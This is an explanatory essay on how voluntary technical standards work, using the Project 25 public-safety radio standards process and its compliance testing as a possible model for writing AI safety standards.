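# Writing AI safety requirements into technical standards: the Project 25 radio process as a model, and its limits

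## Technical standards, Project 25 and the question for AI

Project 25 (P25) is the process by which American police, fire and other public safety agencies set standards for their digital two-way radios, and also the name of those standards. Since around 1990, the agencies have stated what a radio must do, a committee of public safety representatives has decided which of those needs enter the standards, and engineers in an industry association have written the technical text. Standards bodies in Europe and the United States are now writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI), some of them intended to make AI systems safer. P25 is a possible model for that work because the people who depend on the equipment state their needs before the people who build it draft the standards.

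### What a technical standard is

The two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, define a standard as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) quote the full definition in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The definition does not cover physical measurement standards, such as those for mass and time.

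*The ABC's of Standards Activities* (Breitenberg, 2009), an earlier NIST primer, describes two fires that show what technical standards are for. In February 1904, a fire in Baltimore burned for more than thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. Fire companies came from as far away as New York, but many could not help because their hose couplings did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. Twenty-three years later, crews from 20 neighbouring towns were able to save Fall River, Massachusetts, because the towns had agreed on one coupling.

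Standards, unlike laws, are voluntary. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade defines compliance with a standard as voluntary and compliance with a "technical regulation" as mandatory. People often confuse the two terms, according to a trade handbook from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022). Legislators and regulators write laws, while private organisations write most standards in the United States. Breitenberg counted more than 600 such organisations in 2009, with about 50,000 voluntary standards between them. The federal government took part as one interested party among many.

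A company policy is voluntary too, but the company alone writes it and can change it. A company document can still become a standard in practice, as IBM's design for the personal computer did worldwide because the rest of the industry copied it. An AI developer's published safety policy is a company document unless a law or contract holds the company to it. Government guidelines are also distinct from standards. NIST publishes plenty of voluntary guidance on AI, but its March 2026 presentation *The International AI Standards Landscape* separates that guidance from standards proper, which need consensus and a recognised body's approval.

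### How a voluntary document comes to bind

The simplest way for a technical standard to become binding is through legislation. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a professional society with no power to make law, issued a code for steam boilers in 1914. By Breitenberg's count, 49 American states and every Canadian province have since made all or part of it law.

Federal agencies do the same thing through "incorporation by reference", in which a regulation names a standard and makes the standard's contents part of its requirements. Agencies are instructed to look for such standards before writing their own. White House budget office policy, based on a 1995 statute, states a "strong preference" for voluntary consensus standards in both regulation and purchasing (OMB, 2016). An agency may depart from this preference if no suitable standard exists or if the existing one would serve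 its purpose less well.

One problem with the practice is that standards are often copyrighted and sold. When OMB asked for comments on its policy, some people urged that every standard given legal force by a regulation should be free to read online. OMB left the meaning of "reasonably available" to the Office of the Federal Register, which had decided to require agencies to summarise the material and explain where to find it.

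Buyers can make a standard compulsory without any law. In health care, according to Breitenberg, hospitals worry about patient safety and lawsuits, so they often insist on products that meet every relevant standard. A manufacturer that wants their business has to conform. Breitenberg calls such standards "quasi-mandatory".

Radios for emergency services work in much the same way, with grants added. According to APCO's *Project 25 Organizational Overview*, from the Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials, the federal testing programme for P25 equipment is voluntary for manufacturers. But many federal grant programmes strongly encourage agencies to buy equipment that has passed, and numerous state and local agencies accept bids only for equipment on the approved list. A manufacturer can skip the tests, and will then lose those customers. (European law has its own device, the harmonised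 standard, which standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a particular law.)

So whether a standard is voluntary is a poor guide to how much it matters. For AI safety, it is more useful to ask who would insist on conformity and what money or legal power they would have to back that up.

### Four kinds of standard

Standards also differ in what they specify, and much of the confusion about AI standards comes from failing to distinguish between the kinds. Four kinds matter here.

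An interface standard specifies how two products connect so that they work together. With fire hose couplings, for example, it hardly matters which thread towns choose as long as they all choose the same one, and anyone with a hose and a hydrant can check whether the two fit.

A performance standard sets a measured figure that a product must reach. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a water pipe that must withstand a given pressure but can be made of any material. A design standard would instead prescribe copper of a certain gauge. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where they are possible because they leave room for invention. Breitenberg generally agrees but cautions that they are harder to write and that conformity is harder to establish. It is easier to measure the thickness of a copper pipe than to show that a pipe will perform as specified.

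A management system standard covers an organisation and its procedures. The best known is ISO 9001, on quality. An auditor compares a firm's documented policies with the standard, then checks that the firm carries them out. A factory's ISO 9001 certificate shows that it has a procedure for dealing with faulty parts and follows it, but not how many parts are faulty. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard for AI, and NIST notes that some people regard it and its companion documents as the flagship products of the international committee on AI standards.

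The fourth kind is the test method, which specifies how to measure something, including how many samples to take, what order to run the tests in and what statistics to apply. For the water pipe, it would specify how to apply the pressure and for how long. A test method does not have to include a pass mark. It lets two laboratories get the same result for the same pipe, and Breitenberg finds that even performance standards tend to have rigid, prescriptive test methods attached for this reason.

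A single document can mix these kinds, as the pipe standard does by giving both a pressure and a way to test for it. AI safety requirements could also take several of these forms. "The developer shall investigate every serious incident" is a management system requirement. A limit on how often a model gives dangerous instructions would be a performance requirement, and would mean little without an agreed test method.

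### Consensus, accreditation and conformity assessment

Consensus in standards development is weaker than unanimity. Breitenberg explains that it requires participants to hear all views and generally agree, with no sustained objection on a matter of substance. Anyone with a direct interest may take part, state a position and appeal, and no single interest should dominate. This last rule, called "balance", matters because the worth of a consensus depends heavily on who took part. Breitenberg warns that whoever pays for the work can end up dominating it, even if the seats are evenly divided. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) finds that balance has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply it in ways that differ "sometimes dramatically".

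An accreditor checks whether a standards body follows such rules. In the United States this is ANSI, which has described itself as the only accreditor for developers of voluntary consensus standards. It publishes a rulebook, the *Essential Requirements*, and each accredited developer files a yearly compliance form. The 2025 edition remains in force unchanged (ANSI, 2026). When people in this field call a standard "open", they usually mean that its developers worked under such rules.

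A committee can follow every procedural rule and still agree on the wrong number or leave out the most important hazard. An accredited committee has shown that it lets people in, answers their objections and hears appeals, but not that the pressure figure in its pipe standard is high enough. Breitenberg, who is not a critic of the system, says that poorly written standards can make products less safe and entrench inferior technology. Good procedure makes some errors less likely because more people can spot them, but only if at least one participant knows enough to object.

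Laboratories and certifiers can also be accredited, but in a different sense: an outside body has examined their competence to carry out particular tests or audits. An accredited laboratory can be trusted to apply the pressure correctly, but someone else must again decide whether that pressure is the right one.

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Carnahan and Phelps describe two main ways to complete it. In a supplier's declaration, the manufacturer states that its own product conforms, based on tests it ran or paid for. In certification, an independent body makes the statement. Declarations generally suit cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products afterwards. For children's products, American regulators require tests by an independent laboratory. OMB generally favours neither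 method and lets agencies choose.

Either way, the result covers only what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants an electrically safe coffee pot when the standard deals only with the cord. The pot can pass every test and still have a dangerous heating element.

### The origin of Project 25

In the 1980s American public safety agencies had a version of Baltimore's hydrant problem, because one major manufacturer's radio systems did not work with another's. This was true of trunked systems, which share a pool of channels among many users and assign a free one to each call, and of secure systems, which encrypt speech. Digital radio was coming, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the airwaves, was pressing for more efficient use of them, so the agencies faced a new generation of equipment that might have the same problem. They decided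 to settle their requirements together. According to APCO, an initial meeting in September 1989 led to an agreement between APCO, an association of state technology directors called NASTD, and federal agencies. Under it they formed the P25 Steering Committee in 1990. The 25 is the project's number in APCO's sequence. In 1992 the committee signed a memorandum with the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), a trade body and accredited standards developer, which agreed to help turn the users' choices into standards.

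The resulting TIA-102 documents cover digital voice and data for land mobile radio, which includes emergency crews' handheld and vehicle radios and the networks that support them. The central standard, the common air interface, defines the signal between radios so that equipment from different manufacturers can communicate. Further standards cover the connections between other parts of a system. P25 is therefore mainly a set of interface standards, supplemented by performance figures and measurement procedures. ANSI (2014), in a notice for the project's 25th anniversary, lists the other design requirements: the radios had to work in cities and wilderness, cover wide areas from few towers, talk directly to each other away from any tower, and remain compatible with older equipment still in use. They also had to use half the bandwidth of the analogue systems, with comparable sound and much better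 encryption.

### The question for AI

In the Project 25 process, users state their needs, a committee ranks them and an accredited body drafts the text. Could a similar process produce safety standards for AI?

People who work on AI standards have repeatedly told NIST that they need some standards as soon as possible, and that a much wider range of people should help write them. P25 has a worked-out answer to at least the second request. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reported on workshops that looked for lessons for AI in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, sustainable building and medical devices. P25 was not among them, though it is unusual in having an organised body of users at the start of the process.

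AI is also harder to standardize than radio. Narayanan and colleagues say AI standards have been slow to arrive because AI has no agreed definition, changes quickly, and behaves differently from one application to the next. NIST adds that many standards make a technology possible, as a standard for a shared radio signal does, whereas AI standards tend to come after products are already in use. AI standards also deal with people and institutions as much as with technology.

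One difficulty with the comparison is deciding who counts as a user. A fire department chooses, buys and uses its radios, and suffers when they fail. With AI, different people or organizations often fill these roles. A developer builds the model, a deployer (such as a hospital or bank) uses it in its work, and the consequences may fall on a patient or loan applicant who never chose the system and may not know it exists. The developer usually knows far more about the model than the deployer or the person affected.

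The other is what a test proves. Testers can put two radios from different manufacturers on a bench and see whether a call goes through. An AI safety requirement is often a claim about what a system will not do in situations nobody has tried yet, and it is much less clear what passing a test would establish about that.

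## How a user need becomes a P25 standard

A request from a fire department passes through four groups before it becomes a P25 standard. Public safety staff make up two of them, the User Needs Working Group and the P25 Steering Committee. The third, the APCO Project 25 Interface Committee (APIC), includes both users and manufacturers. The fourth, TR-8, is TIA's private radio committee, and it writes the official text.

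New Steering Committee members learn the process from CISA's *Project 25 (P25) Steering Committee Representative Handbook* (2021). CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that provides staff support for the users' groups. The flow charts in *The P25 Standards Process*, a 2011 slide presentation by TIA and the US Department of Commerce's Public Safety Communications Research (PSCR) programme, show more of the decisions. Together, the two documents describe six steps.

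| Step | Who acts | What goes in | What comes out | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User Needs Working Group | An agency's request | An agreed user need | The group's voting members |
| 2 | Steering Committee | The user need | A decision to include it, with a priority | The Steering Committee |
| 3 | APIC task group | The need, plus manufacturers' ideas for meeting it | A technical draft | Users or manufacturers who withhold consensus; then the Steering Committee, which must approve the draft |
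| 4 | TR-8 | The draft | A balloted text | TR-8's voting members |
| 5 | Steering Committee | The balloted text | Adoption as a P25 standard, or refusal | The Steering Committee |
| 6 | TIA | The balloted text and the committee's decision | A published document, with or without the P25 name | TIA |

### Stating and choosing needs

The process usually starts when an agency tells someone in the User Needs Working Group what it is missing. The group answers to two federally supported bodies, each of which supplies a co-chair. One is SAFECOM, which works on communication between emergency services, and the other is a national council of the officials who coordinate it in each state and territory. Any employee of a public safety agency can take part, as can staff of other government agencies with a public safety role. The group holds at least four conference calls and two in-person meetings a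 year, according to CISA's fact sheet *Project 25 (P25) User Needs Working Group (UNWG)* (2022).

Accounts differ on how much manufacturers may participate. In the handbook, CISA allows their representatives to attend as subject matter experts, case by case, when the co-chairs ask for them. APCO describes a looser arrangement in which radio companies and test laboratories attend as observers, who can speak and submit documents on the same terms as everyone else but cannot vote.

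Manufacturers can also bring user needs into the process less formally. In PTIG's *P25 for the Future* (2024), the chair of TR-8 lists customers' tenders, passed on by manufacturers, as a second source of needs. (PTIG, the Project 25 Technology Interest Group, is a non-profit association of radio users, manufacturers and consultants.) These needs can still be real, but they come through companies that hope to sell products to meet them.

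The working group has to decide whether a request reflects what users in general want. In March 2026 it was considering two requests, which its co-chair Scott Wright presented with Lambrou (2026) in *P25 Standards Update & JLMRLTE (LMR-LTE) Interworking Update*. One would fit two conversations into a single radio channel for agencies that do not want a full trunked system. The other would create a common control interface for trunked systems, which only their own manufacturer can now control. The group was surveying users on both, and wanted to know whether the first was "a true user need". The second would make customers less dependent on their system's manufacturer, so I expect users to like it more than some manufacturers do.

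The Steering Committee then decides whether the need merits inclusion and, according to the 2013 revision of PSCR's *Project 25 Documents & Standards Reference*, sets the priorities and scope of the technical work. The committee has up to 21 seats. APCO and NASTD, the two founding associations, appoint four members each, and federal agencies appoint five. Up to eight more come from other public safety organisations that the committee approves. At its founding, the committee had eleven members, with three federal seats and none for other organisations. Either the chair or the vice-chair must come from APCO or NASTD. Manufacturers have no seats of their own, although NASTD has corporate members that sell equipment to state governments.

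Most decisions take a simple majority of the members present, but sending a proposed standard to TR-8 or changing the bylaws takes two-thirds. If all 21 members vote, a draft needs 14 votes to go to TR-8, so any eight members can block it. APCO and NASTD have eight seats between them and could block a draft together, but the five federal members could not do so alone.

The handbook gives no criteria for which needs merit inclusion, but P25's focus on interfaces rules some out. "User friendly" equipment is among the project's official goals, yet the standards leave the look and feel of a radio to its manufacturer. They do not strictly require even a channel knob or a push-to-talk button, according to PTIG's *Project 25 Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). A firefighter who borrows a neighbouring department's radio may be able to reach everyone on it but still have to hunt for the controls.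 This limit matters for AI because many of the needs people raise concern how a system behaves rather than how it connects to other systems.

### Drafting and balloting

APIC carries APCO's name but is formally an ad hoc committee within TIA. Membership is free and open to manufacturers, public safety users and anyone else willing to participate. Users explain what they need, manufacturers propose technologies that might provide it, and a task group develops the proposal into messages, procedures and diagrams. APIC decides by consensus.

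APIC's task groups write drafts rather than standards, but APCO says they deliberately make the drafts look like standards so that TR-8 will have little to rewrite. This helps users a good deal, because much of the technical substance is worked out in a group that is free to join, before the draft reaches a committee where voting costs money.

Attending the meetings is harder. APIC, TR-8 and the Steering Committee meet in the same week three times a year, in different cities, and hold calls in between. Federal grant support for P25 lapsed at the end of 2010, and when it resumed in 2014, it no longer reimbursed users for travel to these meetings.

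After the task group finishes, the Steering Committee holds its two-thirds vote and the draft moves to TR-8. TR-8 has 14 subcommittees, which each cover a subject such as encryption or speech coding. They complete the text under TIA's ANSI-approved procedures, then ballot it and resolve the comments. The usual balance rule applies, and anyone the work might affect can join, but only organisations that have paid an annual fee can vote. Someone from outside TIA can ask the chair for access to meetings and drafts, but can't vote.

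APCO nonetheless calls this stage "vendor-driven", and the two most recent chairs of TR-8, Andy Davis and John Lambrou, have both worked for Motorola Solutions. The manufacturers are rivals, and they sometimes settle a disagreement by putting both answers in the standard. For example, the published standards for the signal between radios include both Motorola's and L3Harris's methods of group regrouping, a way of using channels efficiently when a dispatcher links several groups of users.

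### The users' final vote

When TR-8 has approved a text, it goes back to the Steering Committee, which decides whether to adopt it as a P25 standard. Adoption is not on the handbook's list of two-thirds votes, so a simple majority should be enough, or 11 votes if all 21 members vote. Eight members, enough to keep a draft from going to TR-8, would therefore be too few to block adoption of the finished text.

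Short summaries of P25 often leave this vote out. CISA's 2022 fact sheet on the working group, for example, describes only how users give input and recommend standards, so a reader could reasonably conclude that users only advise while industry decides. PTIG's FAQ includes the final vote in its five-step account but omits the Steering Committee's two earlier decisions.

The adoption vote matters most for documents that users never asked for. TR-8 can start a new standard, or revise or renew an old one, without an entry in the users' list of needs. In PSCR and TIA's flow charts, these documents skip the working group, the first Steering Committee decision and APIC, so the adoption vote is the users' committee's only chance to approve or reject them.

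TIA publishes the text whichever way the vote goes. If the committee has adopted it, "P25" or "Project 25" appears on the cover. Public safety agencies in the United States can get copies free, while companies have to buy them.

The flow charts put adoption before publication. An addendum that lets a radio send its location when the user presses the talk button followed that order. The Steering Committee approved it in October 2024 and TIA published it in March 2025, according to the P25 Steering Committee's *P25 TIA Standards Accepted April 2025* (2025). The same list shows the reverse order for one of the standards that the addendum amends, which was published in November 2019 and approved in October 2020.

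### The 1992 memorandum

The committee and TIA divided power between them in a 1992 memorandum of understanding, which they amended in 1993. In the extracts reproduced in *History Of P25* (2008), the memorandum gives the users' side "exclusive authority to select" the Project 25 standard. TIA receives no payment for its services or expenses, and neither organisation acts as the other's agent. TIA promises reasonable effort, but only as far as its members are willing to take part. The committee does not have to select anything TIA recommends.

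On paper, the memorandum gave users more control over the standard than they have now. PSCR and TIA summarise it as making the users the "sole developers & formulators" of the standard, with TIA helping with documentation. In 2011 the two sides reinterpreted it. TIA now develops general standards for the whole land mobile radio market, which the Steering Committee may then adopt, according to PSCR's *Project 25 Documents & Standards Reference*.

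Under the current understanding, as PTIG (2018) describes it, the committee may select any TIA standards proposal, bulletin or white paper as a P25 standard. But a joint TIA and Project 25 standard must be developed under TIA's own engineering rules, which follow ANSI's requirements. Users and industry can therefore each veto a joint standard, since users cannot write the accredited text and industry cannot declare a text to be a P25 standard.

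TR-8's members can veto a feature by declining to work on it or by voting it down, and then there is no accredited text. If the Steering Committee vetoes a text, manufacturers can still build products to it, but they can't call the text a P25 standard. The committee's veto has force largely because grants and tenders favour P25 equipment. A committee of AI users with the same power over a label would need similar backing.

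If TIA will not cooperate, the memorandum allows the users to seek help from other standards bodies, and allows APCO and NASTD to apply for ANSI's approval themselves. The users have not done this for the standards; TR-8 has created all of the more than 80 documents in the P25 suite. It is hard to tell whether the option gives them any leverage, since starting again elsewhere would require other radio engineers willing to do the work, and most of them presumably work for the same manufacturers.

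Patents could have given individual companies a further veto, because a company that owned an essential technique could have refused to let rivals use it. In a second memorandum, which addresses this problem, each manufacturer agrees to license its essential patents to the others on "fair and reasonable terms" and to tell Project 25 on request which relevant patents it holds.

### The list of needs

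For most of P25's history, users recorded their needs in a document called the Statement of Requirements. In the early years, an agency sent its request to the chair of a user needs committee by fax, email or letter. The chair circulated it to the members for comment, then circulated their comments for further response. The members voted on the request at their next meeting. If they approved it, the chair added the agreed wording to the document. At the following meeting, the members voted on the whole document before sending it to the Steering Committee.

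The Statement of Requirements was already something of a compromise with industry. PSCR described it in 2013 as a balance between what users needed and what manufacturers could implement, given the physical, technological and regulatory limits of the time. A need that no manufacturer could meet might have been left out.

In August 2020 the Steering Committee declared the old document obsolete and replaced it with CISA's *Statement of Project 25 (P25) User Needs* (2020). The new document explains in fairly plain language how a P25 system works and what its parts do, and lists the needs in appendices on services, infrastructure, dispatch consoles and radios. Jim Downes, then a branch chief at CISA, gave the reason in Critical Comms' *P25 Steering Committee, CISA release P25 resource* (2020): most radio users had neither access to the standards nor the time to read them, so they could not take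 much part in developing them. TR-8 helped write the document, so industry helped shape the users' own statement of their needs. The working group now maintains it, and the current version dates from March 2024.

CISA warns readers not to treat the appendices as a specification or take the lists as "complete or binding". Current standards do not cover every need on the lists, some of the features are not on the market, and most P25 systems lack at least some of them. Most of the entries, however, either come from the old Statement of Requirements or describe something the standards already provide. Because the document mixes met and unmet needs, an agency that copied an appendix into a tender could ask for a radio that nobody makes.

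Keeping unmet needs on the list still makes sense, because a list of only what the standards already covered would not help a committee decide what to work on next.

### Link layer encryption, from 2018 to 2026

P25 radios can already encrypt speech and data from end to end, but the signals that set up and manage calls can still reveal which radios and groups are active. Link layer encryption would protect those signals and hide the identities in them. April O'Reilly of CISA, the federal lead for the working group, explains in *SAFECOM and NCSWIC Release LLA and LLE* why such features are wanted: attackers now have tools, such as key-generating software, that the safeguards built into most P25 systems do not address.

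Work on link layer security had begun by February 2018, so the users' request for it is older than that. Davis (2018), in *P25 Standards Update from TIA TR-8 Meetings, Mesa AZ, February 6-8*, listed its definition as "in progress" and called it the first big new technology upgrade for the security of all P25's radio signals. In September 2022 the User Needs Working Group named link layer security among the needs it was addressing.

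On 11 October 2023, engineers from APIC's encryption task group held an information session for users on how the feature would work once the standard was complete. The engineers were still writing the standard, according to CISA's *The P25 Steering Committee, the Compliance Assessment Process and Procedures Task Group*. It was still with the task group in August 2024. By July 2025, the Steering Committee had made "finalizing development and approval" of the standard one of its security priorities, according to its chair, Don Root, in PTIG's *P25 for the Future* (2025).

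In March 2026 Lambrou still listed the service as "drafting" in APIC, though a related revision to the common air interface was in committee review. In August, a conference panel notice in PTIG's *Project 25 News* (2026) described the security improvements as still to come. More than eight years after the first of these reports, the main draft had not reached the users' final vote.

Part of the explanation is the size of the change. Link layer encryption affects nearly every published standard for the signal between radios, as well as the standards for security and for wired connections between systems. Equipment with it must also work with equipment without it, since agencies will not replace all their radios at once.

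A smaller item on Davis's 2018 list did become a standard. It concerned key fill devices, which load encryption keys into radios. A standard already covered the connection between these devices and radios, and the new work would let the devices exchange keys with key management facilities and with each other. Davis listed the work as in progress in February 2018 and was still reporting on it in August 2024. TIA published the standard in the last quarter of 2025, at least seven and a half years after the work began.

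## How P25 radios are tested, and what the process achieved

After the Steering Committee adopts a standard, someone has to check whether the radios on sale meet it. Manufacturers began selling P25 radios in 1995, and for more than a decade police and fire departments mostly had to rely on the manufacturers' own claims that the radios met the standard, according to *First Responders* (2007), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The federal government released its first list of required tests in July 2008.

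### Three kinds of test

TIA publishes three kinds of test document for P25, according to PTIG's *Project 25 Frequently Asked Questions*. Performance tests measure how well a radio transmits and receives, for example how well it picks up a weak signal or keeps its transmissions out of the next channel. Conformance tests compare the messages a radio sends with those in the standard. In interoperability tests, a laboratory connects equipment from different manufacturers and checks that a function works for the user.

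In a group call, one firefighter speaks to a whole team. For such a call, a performance test would show that the radio can receive the channel, a conformance test that it requests a channel from the system correctly, and an interoperability test that the call goes through on another company's system. A radio can pass one of these tests and fail another. If two manufacturers misread the standard in the same way, their radios will work together but won't conform. Radios that do conform may still not connect if their manufacturers chose different options within the standard.

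Manufacturers play a large part in setting these tests. TIA's subcommittees usually write the test procedures alongside the standard. The drafters of the standard then recommend which tests to use, with industry leading and user agencies advising. The Steering Committee votes on the recommendations and forwards them to an advisory panel. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes the final list in Compliance Assessment Bulletins.

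### One requirement, from signal level to pass mark

Receiver sensitivity, the weakest signal a radio can use, is a good example of a requirement because it is easy to measure and users care about it. It matters in a basement or at the edge of a system's coverage.

To measure a radio's reference sensitivity, a tester feeds a known pattern of bits from a signal generator into the radio and counts how many the receiver gets wrong. The tester then lowers the signal's power until the errors reach a set rate. The power at that point is the reference sensitivity, and a lower figure is better. Manufacturers' data sheets usually quote P25 sensitivity at a bit error rate of 5 per cent, or one wrong bit in twenty.

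The measurement method is in one TIA document and the limits are in another, TIA's *Land Mobile Radio Transceiver Performance Recommendations* (2010). The limit is −116 dBm for Class A equipment and −113 dBm for Class B. The unit is logarithmic, with 0 dBm equal to one milliwatt:

power in milliwatts = 10^(dBm/10)

A signal of −116 dBm has a power of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts, and one of −113 dBm has about twice that. A Class B radio may therefore need twice as strong a signal as a Class A radio. Class B roughly matches the older analogue equipment, while Class A is for more demanding uses. A separate limit covers fading, in which a signal strengthens and weakens as the radio moves. This limit is 8 dB higher, or about six times the power.

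Other tests add interference. In the adjacent channel rejection test described by test equipment maker Anritsu, a second generator produces a signal on the neighbouring channel, and the tester combines it with the main signal before both reach the radio. A Class A handheld radio must tolerate an interfering signal 60 dB stronger than the one it is meant to receive, which is a million times the power.

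Where there are two limits, the federal programme only requires a radio to meet the easier one, Class B, according to P25 CAP's *Baseline Common Air Interface Testing Requirements* (2010).

JVCKENWOOD's *Supplier's Declaration of Compliance* for the NX-5200, a handheld radio, shows how a supplier presents the requirement to buyers. EFJohnson, which also makes radio systems, ran the performance tests in its laboratory between March and July 2015. The summary lists the sensitivity requirement as below −116 dBm, the stricter limit, and the result as "P", for pass. It gives no measured value, so a fire chief can't tell whether the radio barely passed or beat the limit by several decibels. This is the usual format. The template for DHS's *Summary Test Report* also pairs each requirement with a "P". If AI developers published safety results this way, readers would not know how close a model had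 come to the limit.

Passing the test is still informative because another laboratory could repeat the measurement and should get nearly the same result. But it does not guarantee a signal in a basement, which also depends on the towers and the building.

### The Compliance Assessment Program

SAFECOM, NIST and the Steering Committee began developing the Compliance Assessment Program, which DHS's Science and Technology Directorate runs, in April 2005. Urgent Communications' *DHS approves labs for P25 compliance program* reported that eight laboratories had been approved. Some belonged to manufacturers, and in May 2009 the radio maker Tait counted itself among four with their own recognised laboratory. According to the accreditation body A2LA, DHS later told laboratories to become accredited by August 2017 to stay in the programme.

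A manufacturer that wants to take part sends its product to a recognised laboratory, then submits a declaration that the product complies and a summary of the test results to DHS. DHS reviews both documents and, if it approves them, posts them on its list of approved equipment. This is a supplier's declaration with some of the safeguards of certification, since DHS has to recognise the laboratory and check the paperwork.

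Only the manufacturer vouches for the product, however. DHS posts the results "as is" and gives no warranty. TIA does not test or certify products. PTIG says that DHS, NIST, TIA and its own member companies avoid the word "certified". It also considers the claim "my equipment is P25 compliant" too vague to be useful, because there are more than 80 documents to comply with. A manufacturer should instead name the interface, service and feature.

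Under the 2010 bulletin, laboratories test each trunked radio for interoperability on at least three trunked systems from different manufacturers. The NX-5200, for example, went through 21 test cases on systems from EFJohnson, Harris and Codan. EFJohnson and Harris tested it on their own systems, and a company called Compliance Testing tested it on Codan's.

Each case had three configurations, one for a radio on its home system and two for a radio roaming onto another, which makes 189 results. By my count from the published summary, 54 are passes and none are failures. The other 135 are notes that a system did not support the function or that the test did not apply. These include all 126 roaming results, because none of the three systems supported this kind of roaming. The bulletin allows this, so the declaration is accurate. But a crew sent to help in the next county may need to roam, and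 an agency could not learn from these tests whether the radio would do it.

The programme has also been slow to cover the connections between systems. TIA published the first version of the standard for linking one P25 system to another in mid-2006. In January 2019 the programme still had no test results for that interface or for the one that connects dispatch consoles, according to PTIG's *ISSI/CSSI Non-CAP Interoperability Testing Template* (2019). PTIG offered manufacturers the template for reporting their own tests in the meantime.

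Part of the problem was that too few laboratories could run the conformance tests for these two interfaces. DHS programme manager Sridhar Kowdley said in ExecutiveGov that the department had brought in an Interior Department laboratory to help. HSToday's *DHS Recognizes DOI Lab to Perform Rigorous P25 CAP Testing* describes that laboratory's work as independent third-party assessment. A laboratory owned by a radio manufacturer is less clearly independent.

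The programme was still active in 2025, when agencies, manufacturers and DHS discussed the testing of new submissions at a quarterly meeting during APCO's annual conference, according to APCO's *P25 Compliance Assessment Program Meeting* (2025).

### What the tests leave out

CISA warns new Steering Committee members that laboratories do not test equipment against all the standards. For example, the 2010 bulletin contained no conformance tests for radios or base stations, and no interoperability tests for conventional mode, the simpler arrangement in which users select a channel themselves. JVCKENWOOD was still declaring compliance with that bulletin in 2015, although DHS's template from around that time includes conventional interoperability tests.

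The bulletin covered only normal temperatures and supply voltages. An agency that wanted evidence of how a radio performed outside those ranges had to write the tests into its purchase contract. TIA's performance standard has sections on heat, humidity, vibration, shock and battery life, but the bulletin required none of those tests. It also left out the standard's limits on audio distortion and its minimum loudspeaker volume, so a radio could get onto the approved list without anyone in the programme measuring how loud it was.

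Results also go out of date. The NX-5200 summary applies to a particular version of the radio's software, and PTIG advises agencies to record which versions they use and compare them with the published documents. PTIG adds that most operators of P25 systems test a radio on their own system before approving it for use. That is sensible, but it suggests that operators do not consider a place on the federal list enough to approve a radio.

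### Delay and early failures

P25 divides a radio system into eight interfaces. The first, the common air interface between radios, took from 1989 to 1993 to complete. GAO found that the process completed no further standards that a manufacturer could build from between 1993 and 2005. It then defined three more interfaces in about two years.

Congress contributed to the change. In the 2005 appropriations process, a conference committee encouraged NIST and the Justice Department to consider interim standards of their own. NIST and its partners set up a procedure for writing them, to use if work on P25 did not speed up. Manufacturers and public safety users responded by doing more standards work and doing it faster. The memorandum with TIA had always allowed the users to seek help elsewhere, but that threat was probably more convincing once a government body with its own engineers was preparing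 to do the work.

The finished air interface had problems too. Between 2003 and 2005, NIST tested conventional radios from six manufacturers, and none passed every part of the interoperability tests. In 2005 a manufacturer tested trunked radios from three companies, with the same result. The problems may have been less serious than this sounds, because a radio that failed one part counted the same as one that failed them all. Another manufacturer's tests in 2006 found that companies were interpreting the standard more consistently.

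According to NIST officials, the main cause was vague wording, which engineers at different companies interpreted differently. Many features were also missing from the standards, so manufacturers supplied them with their own technology, and an agency that came to rely on one could become tied to a single brand. The text had passed through an accredited committee full of radio engineers with its ambiguities intact, and testing equipment from several companies together revealed them.

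### Grants before tests

DHS began encouraging agencies to spend its grants on P25 equipment in 2003. Under SAFECOM's guidance, all new voice systems should be compatible with the standards. An agency that wanted something else had to show in its application that the alternative would improve interoperability. Between 2003 and 2005, New York State and New York City together received $145.5 million in DHS grants for interoperable communications.

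From fiscal year 2007, agencies also had to obtain evidence that P25 equipment had passed all the available tests. But in January 2007 only limited parts of the air interface were clear enough to test, and NIST had not finished the handbook that laboratories needed.

P25 radios were also expensive. Most of the ones first responders used cost around $2,500, two to three times as much as a suitable analogue radio. To get the full benefit, an agency also had to replace its base stations and repeaters. Arlington County, Virginia, which is fairly small, was spending $16.8 million on a complete system.

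GAO's auditors visited 11 localities in four states. Eight were buying P25 radios, and seven of the eight were not using the P25 capabilities. One of the seven, Lee County, Florida, had spent $4.3 million on 2,056 radios. The sample was small and not random, and some of the radios may have become more useful later, when their owners replaced the rest of the system. But it was the best evidence available on the grant policy's results.

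GAO recommended that DHS give agencies more freedom in what they bought until the standards were clear and the products had passed testing. DHS refused, arguing that the change could undermine the public safety community's remaining negotiations with manufacturers. It also expected the standards to be complete within 18 to 24 months. GAO replied that it was not asking anyone to stop buying P25 equipment.

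DHS's argument about bargaining power was reasonable, because manufacturers would have had less reason to finish the standards if agencies could have spent grants on anything. But the policy also rewarded a label that nobody could check, so a manufacturer could get much of the benefit before doing the difficult work. Twelve years later, the programme still had no results for the link between systems, so the forecast was too optimistic.

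Grants did become linked to the tests. By 2010 SAFECOM's guidance told grant applicants to obtain a declaration and test summary from the programme for any P25 equipment. In 2025 PTIG still described the approved list as showing which equipment was eligible for federal grant funding.

### The case for P25

PTIG, whose members include manufacturers, makes the most detailed case for the standards. In June 2025 it counted 3,368 P25 systems on the air worldwide, 981 of them trunked. Fifteen companies made the infrastructure and 14 made radios.

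PTIG also names places where equipment from different companies works together. Alaska, Michigan, Ohio and several other states have systems that accept more than one make of radio. Agencies around Dallas and Fort Worth have linked subsystems from different manufacturers through the standard interface between systems. These examples are better evidence of interoperability than the number of P25 systems, because an agency can buy an entire P25 system from one company.

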